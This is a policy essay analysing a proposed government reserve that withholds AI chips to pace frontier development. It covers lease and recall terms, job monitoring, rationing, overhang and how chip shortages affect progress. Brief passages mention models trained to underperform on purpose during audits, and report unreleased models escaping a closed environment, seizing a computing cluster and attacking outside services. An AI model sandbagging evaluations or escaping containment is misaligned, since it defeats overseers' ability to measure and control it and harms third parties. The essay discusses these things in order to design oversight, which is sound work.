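The lease has to define permitted use in terms an inspector can measure, because "no frontier development" is too vague to enforce. It might cap the number of chips in a single job and the total computation used for any one model, and require the tenant to report where the outputs go. It should also count affiliated companies as one tenant, or a developer could avoid the caps by splitting a large project among subsidiaries.

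Vetting has to establish who will use the chips, which may not be the company that signs the lease. Large cloud companies often rent capacity from smaller ones and then rent it to an AI developer, and SemiAnalysis had heard of tenants subletting parts of their clusters. The simplest rule is to ban subletting. If that would shut out too many small users who depend on an intermediary, the reserve could approve intermediaries and require each one to pass on the full terms of the lease to its customers, including the right to inspect.

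Audit clauses should let inspectors enter the site and see job records, and should require the tenant to keep those records long enough to be useful. The tenant will worry about its trade secrets, so the clauses also have to limit who may read the records and punish leaks.

Without a recall term, a lease amounts to a slow sale. The term needs two versions. If a tenant breaks the rules, the reserve should be able to cut it off immediately and keep the deposit. If the reserve changes its policy, the tenant should get notice and a refund of any rent paid in advance. A training run can save its progress and stop within hours, while a hospital that reads scans with a leased model may need months to move. The notice period should be shorter than a review cycle, or the reserve's operators will still be carrying out one decision when they make the next. Each renewal should also count as a new decision.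 In the current shortage, AI companies have repeatedly renewed their leases on old H100s, so very few return to the market.

Recalling chips would be politically difficult even with a perfect contract. Suppose the reserve has lent a million chips to hospitals, weather services and universities, and then decides that frontier AI can safely speed up. To release those chips, it would have to take them back from their users, who would campaign against every release. The reserve might then release chips more slowly than its own view of the risks would justify.

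### When permitted work frees other chips

The 2024 proposal suggested using chips in the reserve for graphics rendering, less risky AI projects and a joint international AI project. Some of these uses could help frontier developers even if tenants obeyed every rule, because they would move customers off commercial chips.

Suppose makers supply 200 chips. Without a reserve, frontier developers would buy 120 and everyone else 80. Now suppose a reserve buys 100 and lends 80 of them to everyone else. Those users no longer need to buy any, so frontier developers can buy all 100 of the remaining chips. That is only 17% fewer than 120, although the reserve has taken half the supply. If the reserve left its 100 chips idle, frontier developers would have to compete with everyone else for the other 100.

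The same thing can happen inside one company. A developer that rents reserve chips to serve its existing models can switch its own chips to training the next one. The reserve could refuse to rent to frontier developers for any purpose, but their customers could still move to reserve chips and free the same capacity.

Only work that would not otherwise have happened avoids this problem, and such work tends to bring in little rent. Tenants willing to pay the full market rent are mostly people who would have rented commercial chips anyway. The more of its costs a reserve recovers through in-reserve use, the less it probably slows frontier AI. The loan of 80 chips still has some merit, because it protects the universities and hospitals that higher prices would otherwise hit hardest. To protect them and also cut frontier purchases in half, a reserve would have to take 140 of the 200 chips.

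Rendering is the easiest of the three uses to defend, but the chips are not well suited to it. Nvidia's H100 lacks the ray-tracing hardware found in the company's graphics cards, and a TPU is not a graphics chip. Film studios would also probably not have enough work for a million chips.

A joint project could easily use all the reserve's chips. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate, and a million Blackwell chips would exceed that. A project of this size devoted to clean energy or medicine could fit the reserve's purpose. If it trained frontier models, the reserve would be running the largest frontier developer while holding its rivals back. The member governments might be more careful than a private company, and could agree to stop if something went wrong, but frontier AI would still advance. Safety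 research falls somewhere in between, because much of it requires studying very capable models.

### Telling permitted work from frontier work

An operator that owns the building can see how many chips a job uses, how much data they exchange, how much power they draw and how long the job lasts, all without reading the tenant's data. When a developer trains a large model, thousands of chips work in sync for weeks and exchange data constantly. When a company serves a finished model to customers, small groups of chips usually work separately, and their power use rises and falls with the number of requests.

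This might be enough for giant training runs, but developers now also improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training then favours the attempts that worked. Producing the attempts takes a lot of computation and looks much like serving customers. A tenant could produce them on reserve chips and update the model elsewhere. Developers also use existing models to write training data for new ones, and they test new methods on small models first. From outside, these tests may be indistinguishable from a doctoral student's experiments.

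Wiring is a cruder but more reliable control. The reserve could connect the chips within each rack at full speed but link the racks to each other only slowly, which would make it very hard to train a large model across them. The 2024 paper discussed building similar limits into the chips themselves, but called such technical enforcement speculative. A reserve that runs its own building can achieve much of the same effect with cables. However, it would have to install fast links before the chips could do frontier training, which would lengthen the delay between a decision and its effect. Slow links would also do little to stop a tenant from producing training data, since each rack can do that alone.

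Software that flags suspicious jobs would help inspectors decide where to look, but the reserve shouldn't let it cut tenants off automatically. Suppose 1% of 10,000 jobs break the rules, and the software catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag 90 real violations and 495 legitimate jobs. Inspectors could ask the flagged tenants for their records and check them by repeating a sample of the computation on chips the reserve trusts. These checks are slow, and a tenant on bare metal would resist them.

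A reserve would probably do better to screen its tenants than the jobs they run, because it is easier to confirm that a hospital has no frontier AI programme than to work out what every job in a data centre is for. Some tenants would still do contract work for a frontier developer, so the lease needs to require tenants to disclose where their outputs go.

### Public programmes that already share out chips

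Governments already vet users and give them computing time, though they do it to widen access. India has one of the larger schemes, with more than 38,000 GPUs at ₹65 an hour (about 72 US cents, assuming 90 rupees to the dollar), according to the government's Press Information Bureau (2026). The government doesn't own most of these GPUs. Private companies bid to supply the computing time, and in March 2025 their offers averaged ₹115 an hour for 14,517 GPUs. The state would pay up to 40% of the price for eligible users, a ministry told the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2025). A 40% subsidy on ₹115 leaves ₹69, close to the present rate. Some configurations cost far more, such as a server with eight A100s at about ₹3,176 an hour on demand, or nearly ₹400 per chip (IndiaAI, *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*, 2026).

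Start-ups, small firms, researchers, universities and government agencies may apply for chips through the IndiaAI portal, according to Business Standard (2026). They log in with a government digital identity, submit documents, and then request chips with a draft bill attached. Officials approve the user first, then each request. By March 2026 they had approved 190 projects, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). A reserve could copy this procedure almost unchanged, but it would have to reverse India's priorities. India pays the whole compute bill for teams that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on, and only 40% for most other uses, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

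A resale ban also matters when public chips rent for less than the market rate. A tenant who rented 1,000 H100s at 72 cents an hour and sublet them at the October market rate of $2.74 would make a profit of almost $18 million in a year. A reserve that charged hospitals or universities less than the market rent would give them the same incentive to sublet, on a far larger scale.

Other countries' programmes are smaller or less advanced. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the largest machine in the UK's AI Research Resource, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. In the United States, the NAIRR pilot gives researchers and teachers time on computers that federal agencies and companies contribute. It is the forerunner of the permanent resource that the four senators want. California passed a law in 2025 to plan a public cluster called CalCompute, but building it depends on later funding.

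None of these programmes could set the pace of frontier AI. India's entire pool is less than 1% of the roughly four million chips a reserve would get each year by buying half of Nvidia's output. Indian officials approved 190 projects in about the first year of the scheme without having to judge whether the work would bring the next generation of models closer.

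## Deciding how many chips to release at each review

In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues gave an example of how a reserve's six-monthly reviews might go. At the first review, the operators find that AI has been moving somewhat too fast for society to adapt, so they fill only 50% of each order from the previous six months. The reserve buys the other half and keeps it for at least another six months.

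The footnote also describes a milder finding, in which the operators think current and near-future compute is safe, even with better algorithms and data, but worry about the generation of models after that. They could then publish the measures of safety and societal resilience they want developers and governments to focus on before the next review. The operators could also halve orders now and announce what would persuade them to stop halving them.

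### Withholding half for two cycles

The example stops before the reserve has to release anything. A simple model with illustrative numbers shows what happens next. Users begin with 100 units of installed compute. Chipmakers deliver 40 units in the first six-month cycle, and deliveries grow by 30% each cycle, to 52 in the second and 67.6 in the third. No chips fail, the reserve's purchases don't change how much the makers produce, and released chips start work at once.

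Without a reserve, users have 140 units after six months, 192 after a year and 259.6 after eighteen months. If the reserve withholds half of the deliveries in the first two cycles, users have 120 units after six months and 146 after a year, and the reserve by then holds 46. Without the reserve, users would have reached 146 units in the seventh month, so after a year they are about five months behind. If deliveries arrive evenly, users have also done about 15% less computation during that year.

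Suppose the operators are satisfied and release all 46 units in the third cycle, along with everything the makers deliver. Users then have 259.6 units, the same as if the reserve had never existed. But they started from 146 units rather than 192, so their compute grows by 78% in six months instead of 35%.

This is the problem of overhang, which *Cruxes for overhang* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) defines as how much leading developers could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to, mainly by using more compute for training. After a pause, developers might catch up to where they would have been, or resume at the old rate and stay behind for good. Stein-Perlman expects something in between, because developers learn from each training run and a very large run goes better after a smaller one. In the model, users recover all of the missing compute, but not the computation they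 would have done with it that year or whatever they would have learned from it.

There is little historical evidence for a full catch-up after a pause. Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for a case where an outside event stopped progress and rapid growth followed. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled around the Second World War while jet engines were being developed for aircraft. It then rose very quickly from 1963, once someone put a jet engine in a record-breaking car.

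But Heninger's explanations for the lack of examples apply poorly to a compute reserve. One is that banning a technology reduces demand for its inputs, so the inputs improve more slowly. A reserve keeps buying chips and may even raise demand for them. Another is that governments rarely lift a restriction completely. A reserve, however, is supposed to release what it holds. A third is that investors and skilled people leave a field when a ban makes its future doubtful. They would have less reason to leave if they knew the government was storing millions of chips for later use.

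A chip shortage in the market also gives less protection against a jump after a pause when a government has stored the missing chips, because developers don't have to wait for factories to make them. Commenters on *Against argument from overhang risk* disagreed about whether a hardware shortage makes such a jump less likely.

### Ways to let the chips go

The operators could spread the release over several cycles, stop withholding chips but never release the stockpile, or keep withholding a smaller share. The table extends the model for another year, with deliveries still growing by 30% per cycle. Percentages show growth over the previous six months.

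| Policy after the first year | Users' compute, month 18 | Month 24 | Month 30 | Delay at month 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve at any time | 259.6 (+35%) | 347.5 (+34%) | 461.7 (+33%) | none |
| Release all 46 units at once | 259.6 (+78%) | 347.5 (+34%) | 461.7 (+33%) | none |
| Release them in three equal parts | 228.9 (+57%) | 332.1 (+45%) | 461.7 (+39%) | none |
| Stop withholding, never release | 213.6 (+46%) | 301.5 (+41%) | 415.7 (+38%) | 2.4 months |
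| Keep withholding about 20% | 199.8 (+37%) | 269.7 (+35%) | 360.7 (+34%) | 5.3 months |

Growth speeds up even if the reserve never releases a chip, because users again get every new chip and start from a smaller base. The delay also shrinks, because its length in months is roughly the stockpile divided by monthly deliveries, and deliveries grow while the stockpile stays at 46 units. To hold the delay at 5.3 months, the reserve has to keep about a fifth of every cycle's deliveries for as long as this growth continues. By month 30 it would hold 101 units, slightly more than all users had at the start.

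So a reserve can't make up for a delay without making users' compute grow faster than it otherwise would have. Its operators can only choose how to spread out the extra growth. Stein-Perlman suggests a gradually rising ceiling on training compute instead of one that suddenly ends, and a staged release is similar. Releasing chips in stages also lets the operators stop halfway if the first batch leads to trouble. If the chips have been stored uninstalled, the wait for buildings and power will force a staged release.

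Never releasing the chips avoids the sharpest jump, but it turns the reserve into an expensive production quota. The chips may stay in the reserve by default. Heninger points out that the coalition that wins a temporary restriction usually still exists when the restriction is due to end, while the industry that opposes it may have lost money and influence. When American scientists ended their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, they replaced it with strict guidelines. The reserve's operators would also know that the public would blame them for a disaster after a release but would be much less likely to notice the benefits lost by waiting.

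The reserve could instead release the 46 units only for specified uses, such as serving customers or safety research. The Institute for Progress (2026), an American think tank, proposes something similar if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, which is to encourage companies to move talent and compute into spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safe. But if the condition covers only the released chips, a developer can get around it as it could with leased chips, by moving its customers' work onto them and training on the chips it already owns.

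A condition on how a company uses all its compute would close this gap. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that developers spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and perhaps 25% on safety research. Because inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used that share to improve its own models would then be helping its competitors too. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated training data, since either would let them use the 70% to prepare the next model. A reserve could make these promises a condition of receiving any chips, but it would then need auditors inside every frontier developer.

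### Whether a temporary delay is worth having

A temporary delay might give safety researchers time to catch up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a scenario in which AI advances from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. Both figures are illustrative judgements from the AI Futures Project.

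In one of Gan's policies, a developer puts all its compute into safety research for a year while that compute quadruples. It then follows the original development path a year late. Because it now has four times the compute, this takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only about 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces this kind of danger.

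A compute reserve can delay developers but can't make them use the delay this way. A developer that is short of chips may cut safety research first to keep its main training run going. Once the reserve releases more chips, the developer has a strong incentive to use them to move faster. The good result in Gan's scenario comes from how the developer divides its compute, so a reserve would probably need something like the AI Futures Project's minimum shares to come close to that result.

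The argument against a temporary delay is that it shortens a later stage, when time may be worth more. Without a reserve, users in the model take about 11 months to go from 146 units to 259.6. They take six months if the reserve withholds chips for two cycles and then releases them all. Stein-Perlman and the AI Futures Project think that time near the most dangerous models is especially valuable, since researchers can then study those models and use them in safety work. Heninger adds that people would have less time to get used to each level of capability before the next arrived.

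Gan's scenario complicates this argument because some of the danger comes from having a risky model in use. Passing quickly through the riskiest levels therefore reduces exposure. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the developer resumes with more compute and gets through the later levels faster. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the chance, because the developer has a more dangerous model in use while it waits.

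That result assumes that the danger of each advance depends on how far capability moves, not how fast. Gan says a rapid catch-up could add risk if danger rises more than proportionally with speed, which is what people who worry about overhang have in mind. Danger probably does rise this way, at least for very fast jumps, since developers would have less time to test each model before starting on the next.

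A temporary delay is easiest to defend when it gives people time to finish a specific task that doesn't need stronger models. If power companies need five months to fix software flaws that the next models could exploit, a five-month delay is useful even if releasing the chips later lets AI development make up all the lost time. A general hope that society will adapt is a weaker reason, because the later release leaves less time between one set of changes and the next.

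### What evidence the operators could use

A good indicator would change early enough to affect the decision and be hard for companies to manipulate. Tests of what models can do are the obvious starting point. The AI Futures Project suggests a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests that developers can't prepare for. A developer could also train its model to do badly on purpose when auditors test it. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this, for instance by training the model further on the tested tasks to bring out hidden ability. A reserve would make cheating more tempting, since billions of dollars' worth of chips might depend on the score.

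Auditors also need to test models that companies haven't released. Otherwise a developer with an alarming result in May could keep the model to itself until after a June review.

Tests run in good faith can still disagree. According to the Institute for Progress, Anthropic's own benchmarks suggest that its Mythos models put AI progress on a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A reserve might withhold chips if it relied on Anthropic's results and release them if it relied on Epoch AI's.

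The share of AI research that AI systems carry out might give the earliest warning, because automation could make later progress much faster. But companies hold the records and can largely decide what counts as AI-led work. A high share also might not mean faster progress, since the Institute for Progress thinks that even full automation might only maintain the present rate. The measure seems more useful for deciding which companies to examine closely than for withholding a fixed number of chips.

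Incident counts arrive late and depend on companies' willingness to report. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of the closed environment where the company was running them, took over one of its computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. An incident that serious should influence a release decision, but a simple count could mislead. Incidents may rise just because more people use AI, and a reserve that withheld chips after each report would give companies a reason to report less. The reserve could reduce that problem by punishing companies far more for concealing an incident than for having one.

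The operators could rely on outside assessors to judge the state of safeguards. The AI Futures Project proposes giving several groups of assessors the same access as employees and asking each to estimate the danger from a company's future work. The government would take a weighted average and might set a limit such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. This method estimates danger before a failure happens, which matters if the first serious failure could be impossible to recover from. But it is also the most subjective of the measures, and companies would pressure the assessors. A government could also use the estimates to punish a company it disliked, though this would be harder if the reserve used them only to set one withholding share for the whole market.

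Measures of society's resilience, such as how quickly hospitals fix known software flaws, are difficult for developers to fake. But tying chip releases to them would deny developers chips because of other people's failures, and a government that wanted a slowdown could cause one by neglecting its own defences.

Better evidence would cost little compared with the chips. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, at least $84 million a year. That is about 0.04% of the $215 billion it would cost to buy half of Nvidia's yearly supply of chips.

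### Fixed triggers or judgement

The government could commit in advance to a rule, such as keeping half of all deliveries whenever a capability score rises faster than a set rate. Chipmakers and developers could then plan around the rule, and lobbyists would have less to argue about at each review. Fixed thresholds may also be easier to agree on. The Institute for Progress notes that some disagreements about slowing AI come from different predictions about how far research automation can go. People who doubt it will go far can accept a threshold they don't expect to be reached.

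But a fixed rule is only as reliable as the test it uses. Companies learn to game the test, and models may reach the maximum score on an old test while becoming dangerous in ways it doesn't measure.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for revising limits regularly. In its model, a company knows at least as much about a technology as the regulator and may care less about harm to others. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn. The rule with the best worst-case result is a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. When the technology can take only a finite number of levels, this is also the only rule with that result that the regulator would not later have reason to replace. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about quotas that change with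 the regulator's beliefs.

The model in *Technology Speed Limits* treats scaling up as irreversible, which fits a reserve that can't take back the chips it has sold. But the model assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society and can cap the technology itself. A reserve's operators may have other motives, and they control only chips.

A mixed rule might suit a reserve better than a fully automatic or fully discretionary one. A trigger could start the withholding automatically, while a release would require judgement, because the operators can reverse a mistaken decision to withhold at the next review but can't easily correct a mistaken release. To keep them from holding chips forever out of caution, the law could require them to vote every year on whether to keep the stockpile and to publish their reasons.

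### Is six months too long?

Leading developers now release new models every few months or even more often, so operators who met every six months would often consider evidence about models that developers had already replaced. This delay could matter much more if AI research speeds up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the same 18-month scenario and finds that the first half of the rise in capability takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Three quarters of the danger falls in those last three months. Operators who met in month 12 would not meet again until month 18, when those three months had already passed.

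The same paper suggests that a safe interval between reviews can become unsafe during a long pause. In its scenario, two countries agree to stop frontier development, but their installed compute keeps doubling every six months. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the frozen frontier. Two years later it would need only 5.74 months, a little less than one review cycle. If a reserve held the new chips, installed compute would grow more slowly, and so would this danger. But a member government could quickly bring the danger back by seizing the chips stored on its territory.

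Reviewing the evidence monthly would help, but changing the flow of chips every month would achieve much less. In the model, one month's deliveries in the first cycle are less than 7% of installed compute, so even withholding all of them would hardly affect a training run already under way. Buyers building data centres also need to know how many chips to expect. The reserve could keep six-month reviews for ordinary decisions, collect evidence continuously, and let the operators call an emergency meeting to stop a planned release.

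### Why buyers would pad their orders

The 50% rule gives buyers a reason to exaggerate their orders. A company that needs 1,000 chips and expects to get half its order will ask for 2,000. In the first cycle of the model, users want 40 units. If they double their orders to a total of 80 and the reserve fills half, they get all 40 units the makers produce and the reserve gets nothing. To avoid this, the reserve has to set its cut as a share of production, not of each order.

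Even then, buyers will compete over what remains. Suppose a university needs 2 units, a start-up needs 8 and a frontier developer needs 30, and the reserve divides 20 units among them in proportion to their orders. If all three order what they need, they get 1, 4 and 15. If the developer orders 90 instead, it gets 18, the start-up gets 1.6 and the university gets 0.4. The others will inflate their orders next time, and soon the reserve will be able to tell very little from the orders about what anyone needs.

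*Fair Dynamic Rationing* (2021) credits Lee and colleagues (1997) with showing that proportional rationing can lead buyers to overstate their demand. Sanabria (2026), in *Supply Chain Networks*, analyses this "shortage game" across a network of suppliers and finds that inflated orders never lower total deliveries but do change who gets them. They can also spread the shortage, because a buyer that inflates its needs orders too much from all its suppliers. A supplier with capacity to spare may then run short and ration customers who weren't involved in the original shortage. If cloud companies padded their plans because of the reserve, makers of memory and networking equipment might see demand that wasn't real.

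Deposits are a common remedy for padded orders, but a refundable deposit would do little to discourage them. A 10% deposit on a $40,000 chip costs the buyer about $90 in interest over six months at 4.5%. A non-refundable fee would work only if it were very large. Suppose the shortage makes a chip worth $40,000 more to a buyer than the reserve's price. If the reserve fills half of each order, a buyer who orders two extra chips gets one more, so padding is profitable unless the fee is at least $20,000 per chip ordered. With fees that high, the reserve might as well auction the chips, and frontier developers would outbid most other users.

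The reserve could ignore current orders and allot chips according to past use, as governments have sometimes done with carbon permits. Buyers can't inflate a record that already exists. But if the reserve updates the record every cycle, companies will acquire more chips now to earn a bigger allotment later. If it uses a fixed date from before the scheme began, new companies get nothing unless it sets some chips aside for them. Past use would also give the largest allotments to the frontier developers that the reserve is meant to slow down.

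A common ceiling seems better suited to the reserve's purpose. Under this rule, which economists call the uniform rule, each buyer gets what it asks for up to the same ceiling, and the reserve sets the ceiling so that the orders use up the whole release. In the example, the ceiling is 10 units, so the university gets its 2, the start-up gets its 8, and the developer gets 10 whether it asks for 30 or 90. A buyer that wants chips only for its own use gains nothing by exaggerating its order.

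A small buyer could still order extra chips to resell, and a large one could split itself into several companies. The reserve would have to count affiliated companies as one buyer and ban resale, as it would for leases. It could also ask for proof that a buyer has enough electricity to run its order. One megawatt can run about 480 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, so an order for 100,000 needs a site with more than 200 megawatts, which is hard to fake.

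## How much a chip shortage would slow frontier AI

Withholding chips slows AI only if developers would have run them, and data-centre space or power may be scarcer than chips. If chipmakers deliver 100 chips but developers have the space and power to run only 70, a reserve can take 30 without slowing anyone down. If it takes 50, developers can run only 50, 20 fewer than they would have without the reserve.

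### Chips or power

In 2024 and 2025, power for data centres was the most common limit on new AI capacity. By spring 2026, chip production had become the tighter limit, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for its most advanced production was about three times its capacity. Customers have booked its newest production lines through 2028. Memory is also in short supply, partly because manufacturers cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money on it.

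The main constraint varied between companies. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI executives said in early 2026 that their problem had shifted from power to chips.

It is less clear how much chips were limiting AI in late 2026. In October, Jensen Huang called power "one of the major bottlenecks", and Elon Musk said that power, cooling and infrastructure were holding AI back more than chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *BE, VRT, VST And Other Power Stocks Rally*. The Week's *Data centers* reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies may complete only half of their planned data-centre capacity in the near term. But chips were still scarce in November. AMD's chief executive said demand exceeded supply, and the memory maker Micron had already sold more than 75% of its deliveries for fiscal 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’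 inflated expectations*.

Some companies probably have empty buildings because they lack chips, while others have more chips than they can house. SpaceX plans to add 20 gigawatts of power and cooling next year so that neither delays its planned 13 gigawatts of computing. If it succeeds, every chip a reserve withholds from it will reduce the computing it can run.

If Goldman Sachs is right and chip orders match the planned data centers, a reserve could take half the chips without slowing anyone until the data centers were ready. Until then, it would save companies the cost of chips they couldn't plug in. Withholding chips can still slow developers during a power shortage. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a developer with a fixed power supply can grow by replacing its old chips, unless the reserve has the new ones.

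### Effective compute

When chips are the limit, the effect of a shortage depends on how much progress comes from chips. Developers also improve their models by finding methods that need less computation for the same result. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the old result with a third of the computation, the same chips provide three times as much effective compute.

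*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of growth in training compute and in efficiency. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If it grows fivefold a year and efficiency triples, effective compute grows 15-fold. If a chip shortage cuts the growth in training compute to 2.5-fold, effective compute still grows 7.5-fold.

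If a chip shortage cut annual growth in training compute from 15-fold to 7.5-fold, AI progress would continue at about 74% of its former rate, leaving developers about three months behind after a year. Capability has tended to rise by about the same amount each time developers multiply training compute by a given factor, so the rate of progress is roughly proportional to the logarithm of annual compute growth. The logarithm of 7.5 is about 74% of the logarithm of 15.

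| Yearly growth in efficiency | Effective compute before the shortage | During the shortage | Share of former rate | Delay after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7.5 times a year | 3.75 times | 66% | 4.1 months |
| 3 times | 15 times | 7.5 times | 74% | 3.1 months |
| 6 times | 30 times | 15 times | 80% | 2.4 months |
| 10 times | 50 times | 25 times | 82% | 2.1 months |

Nobody knows which row is right. The estimate of three times a year covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of general data. Estimates for the whole process of building a model include 3.5 and 10 times a year, and six is a value in between. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the 3.5 figure, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to about 37. The same shortage would leave 70% of the former rate at the low end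 of that interval and 87% at the high end.

The slope that Cunningham and colleagues use implies that halving the yearly growth multiple of compute would slow progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points a year, if efficiency keeps growing as before. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

### Why research might slow down too

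The table assumes that researchers keep finding better methods at the same rate however few chips they have, which is doubtful because they need chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments and other training that didn't end up in a product. Epoch AI later found that final runs also used less than half of research and development compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers.

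Some methods may also help little without a lot of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models and removed modern improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements less than doubled efficiency. Together, they made a model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network used in language models before today's transformers.

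They then trained both types at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they put the gap at 352 times, excluding gains from a later correction to how developers balanced model size and training data. In their reconstruction of progress from 2012 to 2023, 88% of the efficiency gains, measured in logarithms, came from the transformer and that correction, both of which improve efficiency more at larger scale.

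If 88% of efficiency growth slows in proportion to compute growth, the shortage in the worked case leaves 59% of the former rate instead of 74%. This is a rough use of Gundlach and colleagues' result, because they extrapolated a long way from very small models and didn't cover reinforcement learning or anything invented after 2023.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) suggests otherwise. It fitted statistical models to historical data and found little sign that new methods had changed how performance scales with compute. Controlled experiments seem better suited to this question, because compute and methods improved together in that data and their effects are hard to separate. But the experiments would have to be repeated at a much larger scale to settle the question.

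Whitfill and colleagues assume the strongest dependence on compute. They forecast the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Their main model treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. When they add research staff as a second input, the same halving reduces the time horizon's growth rate by about 45%. In the worked case, the time horizon would grow at about 57% of its former rate under the main model and about 62% with research staff included.

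A test of part of the theory used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose developers used the same methods at several sizes. Across 30 data points, time horizon rose with training compute along roughly the same slope. This supports the link between compute and capability, but it doesn't show that algorithmic progress comes only from experiments.

One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown delays the date when models can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower rate. The dates extrapolate a trend measured only up to 2025, but the long delays don't depend on getting the starting point exactly right.

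### Replacing experiments with people or AI

A developer short of chips could hire more researchers to design experiments more carefully. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked for evidence of this substitution at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Using 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, they estimated how far the firms shifted from people to chips as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. They expressed this as an elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

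The simpler model gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so people and compute replace each other easily. The second model counts how many experiments a firm can run near the size of its leading AI models, and gives an elasticity of about zero, so people and compute can barely replace each other. The results differ because raw compute has become much cheaper while an experiment near the frontier has become more expensive.

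The difference greatly affects how much a reserve could slow AI research. Suppose a shortage halves a developer's experiment compute, the developer doubles its research staff, and the two inputs start out equally important. Its research effort rises by about 15% if the elasticity is 2.58, but falls by half if the elasticity is zero.

The data are too weak to show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024, although it may define these categories differently. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but few people outside the firms would know whether it had. The second model seems more plausible for new architectures, which researchers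 may have to test at large scale, and the first for work such as making existing code run faster.

AI systems can replace some researchers, but they also need chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a shortage, AI coders and experiments would compete for the same chips.

Each new AI model may get more research done with the same chips, an advantage human researchers lack. If this effect becomes strong enough, progress could accelerate without any new chips, and a reserve would lose much of its influence. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this requires research productivity to rise by at least 15% for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They put the recent figure at about 9%, which is probably too high because it relies on Anthropic staff's own claim that AI makes them four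 times as productive. But they think the figure is rising.

Their threshold is a rough calculation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the replacement of human researchers in more detail, but leaves the limits set by compute for experiments to future work. If AI research passed the threshold, a government that wanted to slow it would need to regulate research automation directly.

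### Moving chips away from customers

Developers can also make up for a chip shortage by moving chips from serving customers to research. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that relays Epoch AI's figures, puts the company's total compute bill at $6.8 billion. On these estimates, about 60% of the compute went to developing models, and most of the rest presumably went to serving customers. Moving half of the customers' share to research would have given Anthropic's researchers roughly a third more compute.

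These figures come from press reports of the company's projections, and the split has probably changed since then. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026.

A shortage would probably affect ordinary users before it affected frontier training. CNAS lists options for a company short of compute, including stricter usage limits, higher prices, less research and smaller models. Anthropic had already tightened its usage limits at peak hours. But a developer that cuts service to protect its research loses revenue and helps its rivals, so it is more likely to do so for six months than for three years. Withholding chips for a short period may therefore do little to slow research.

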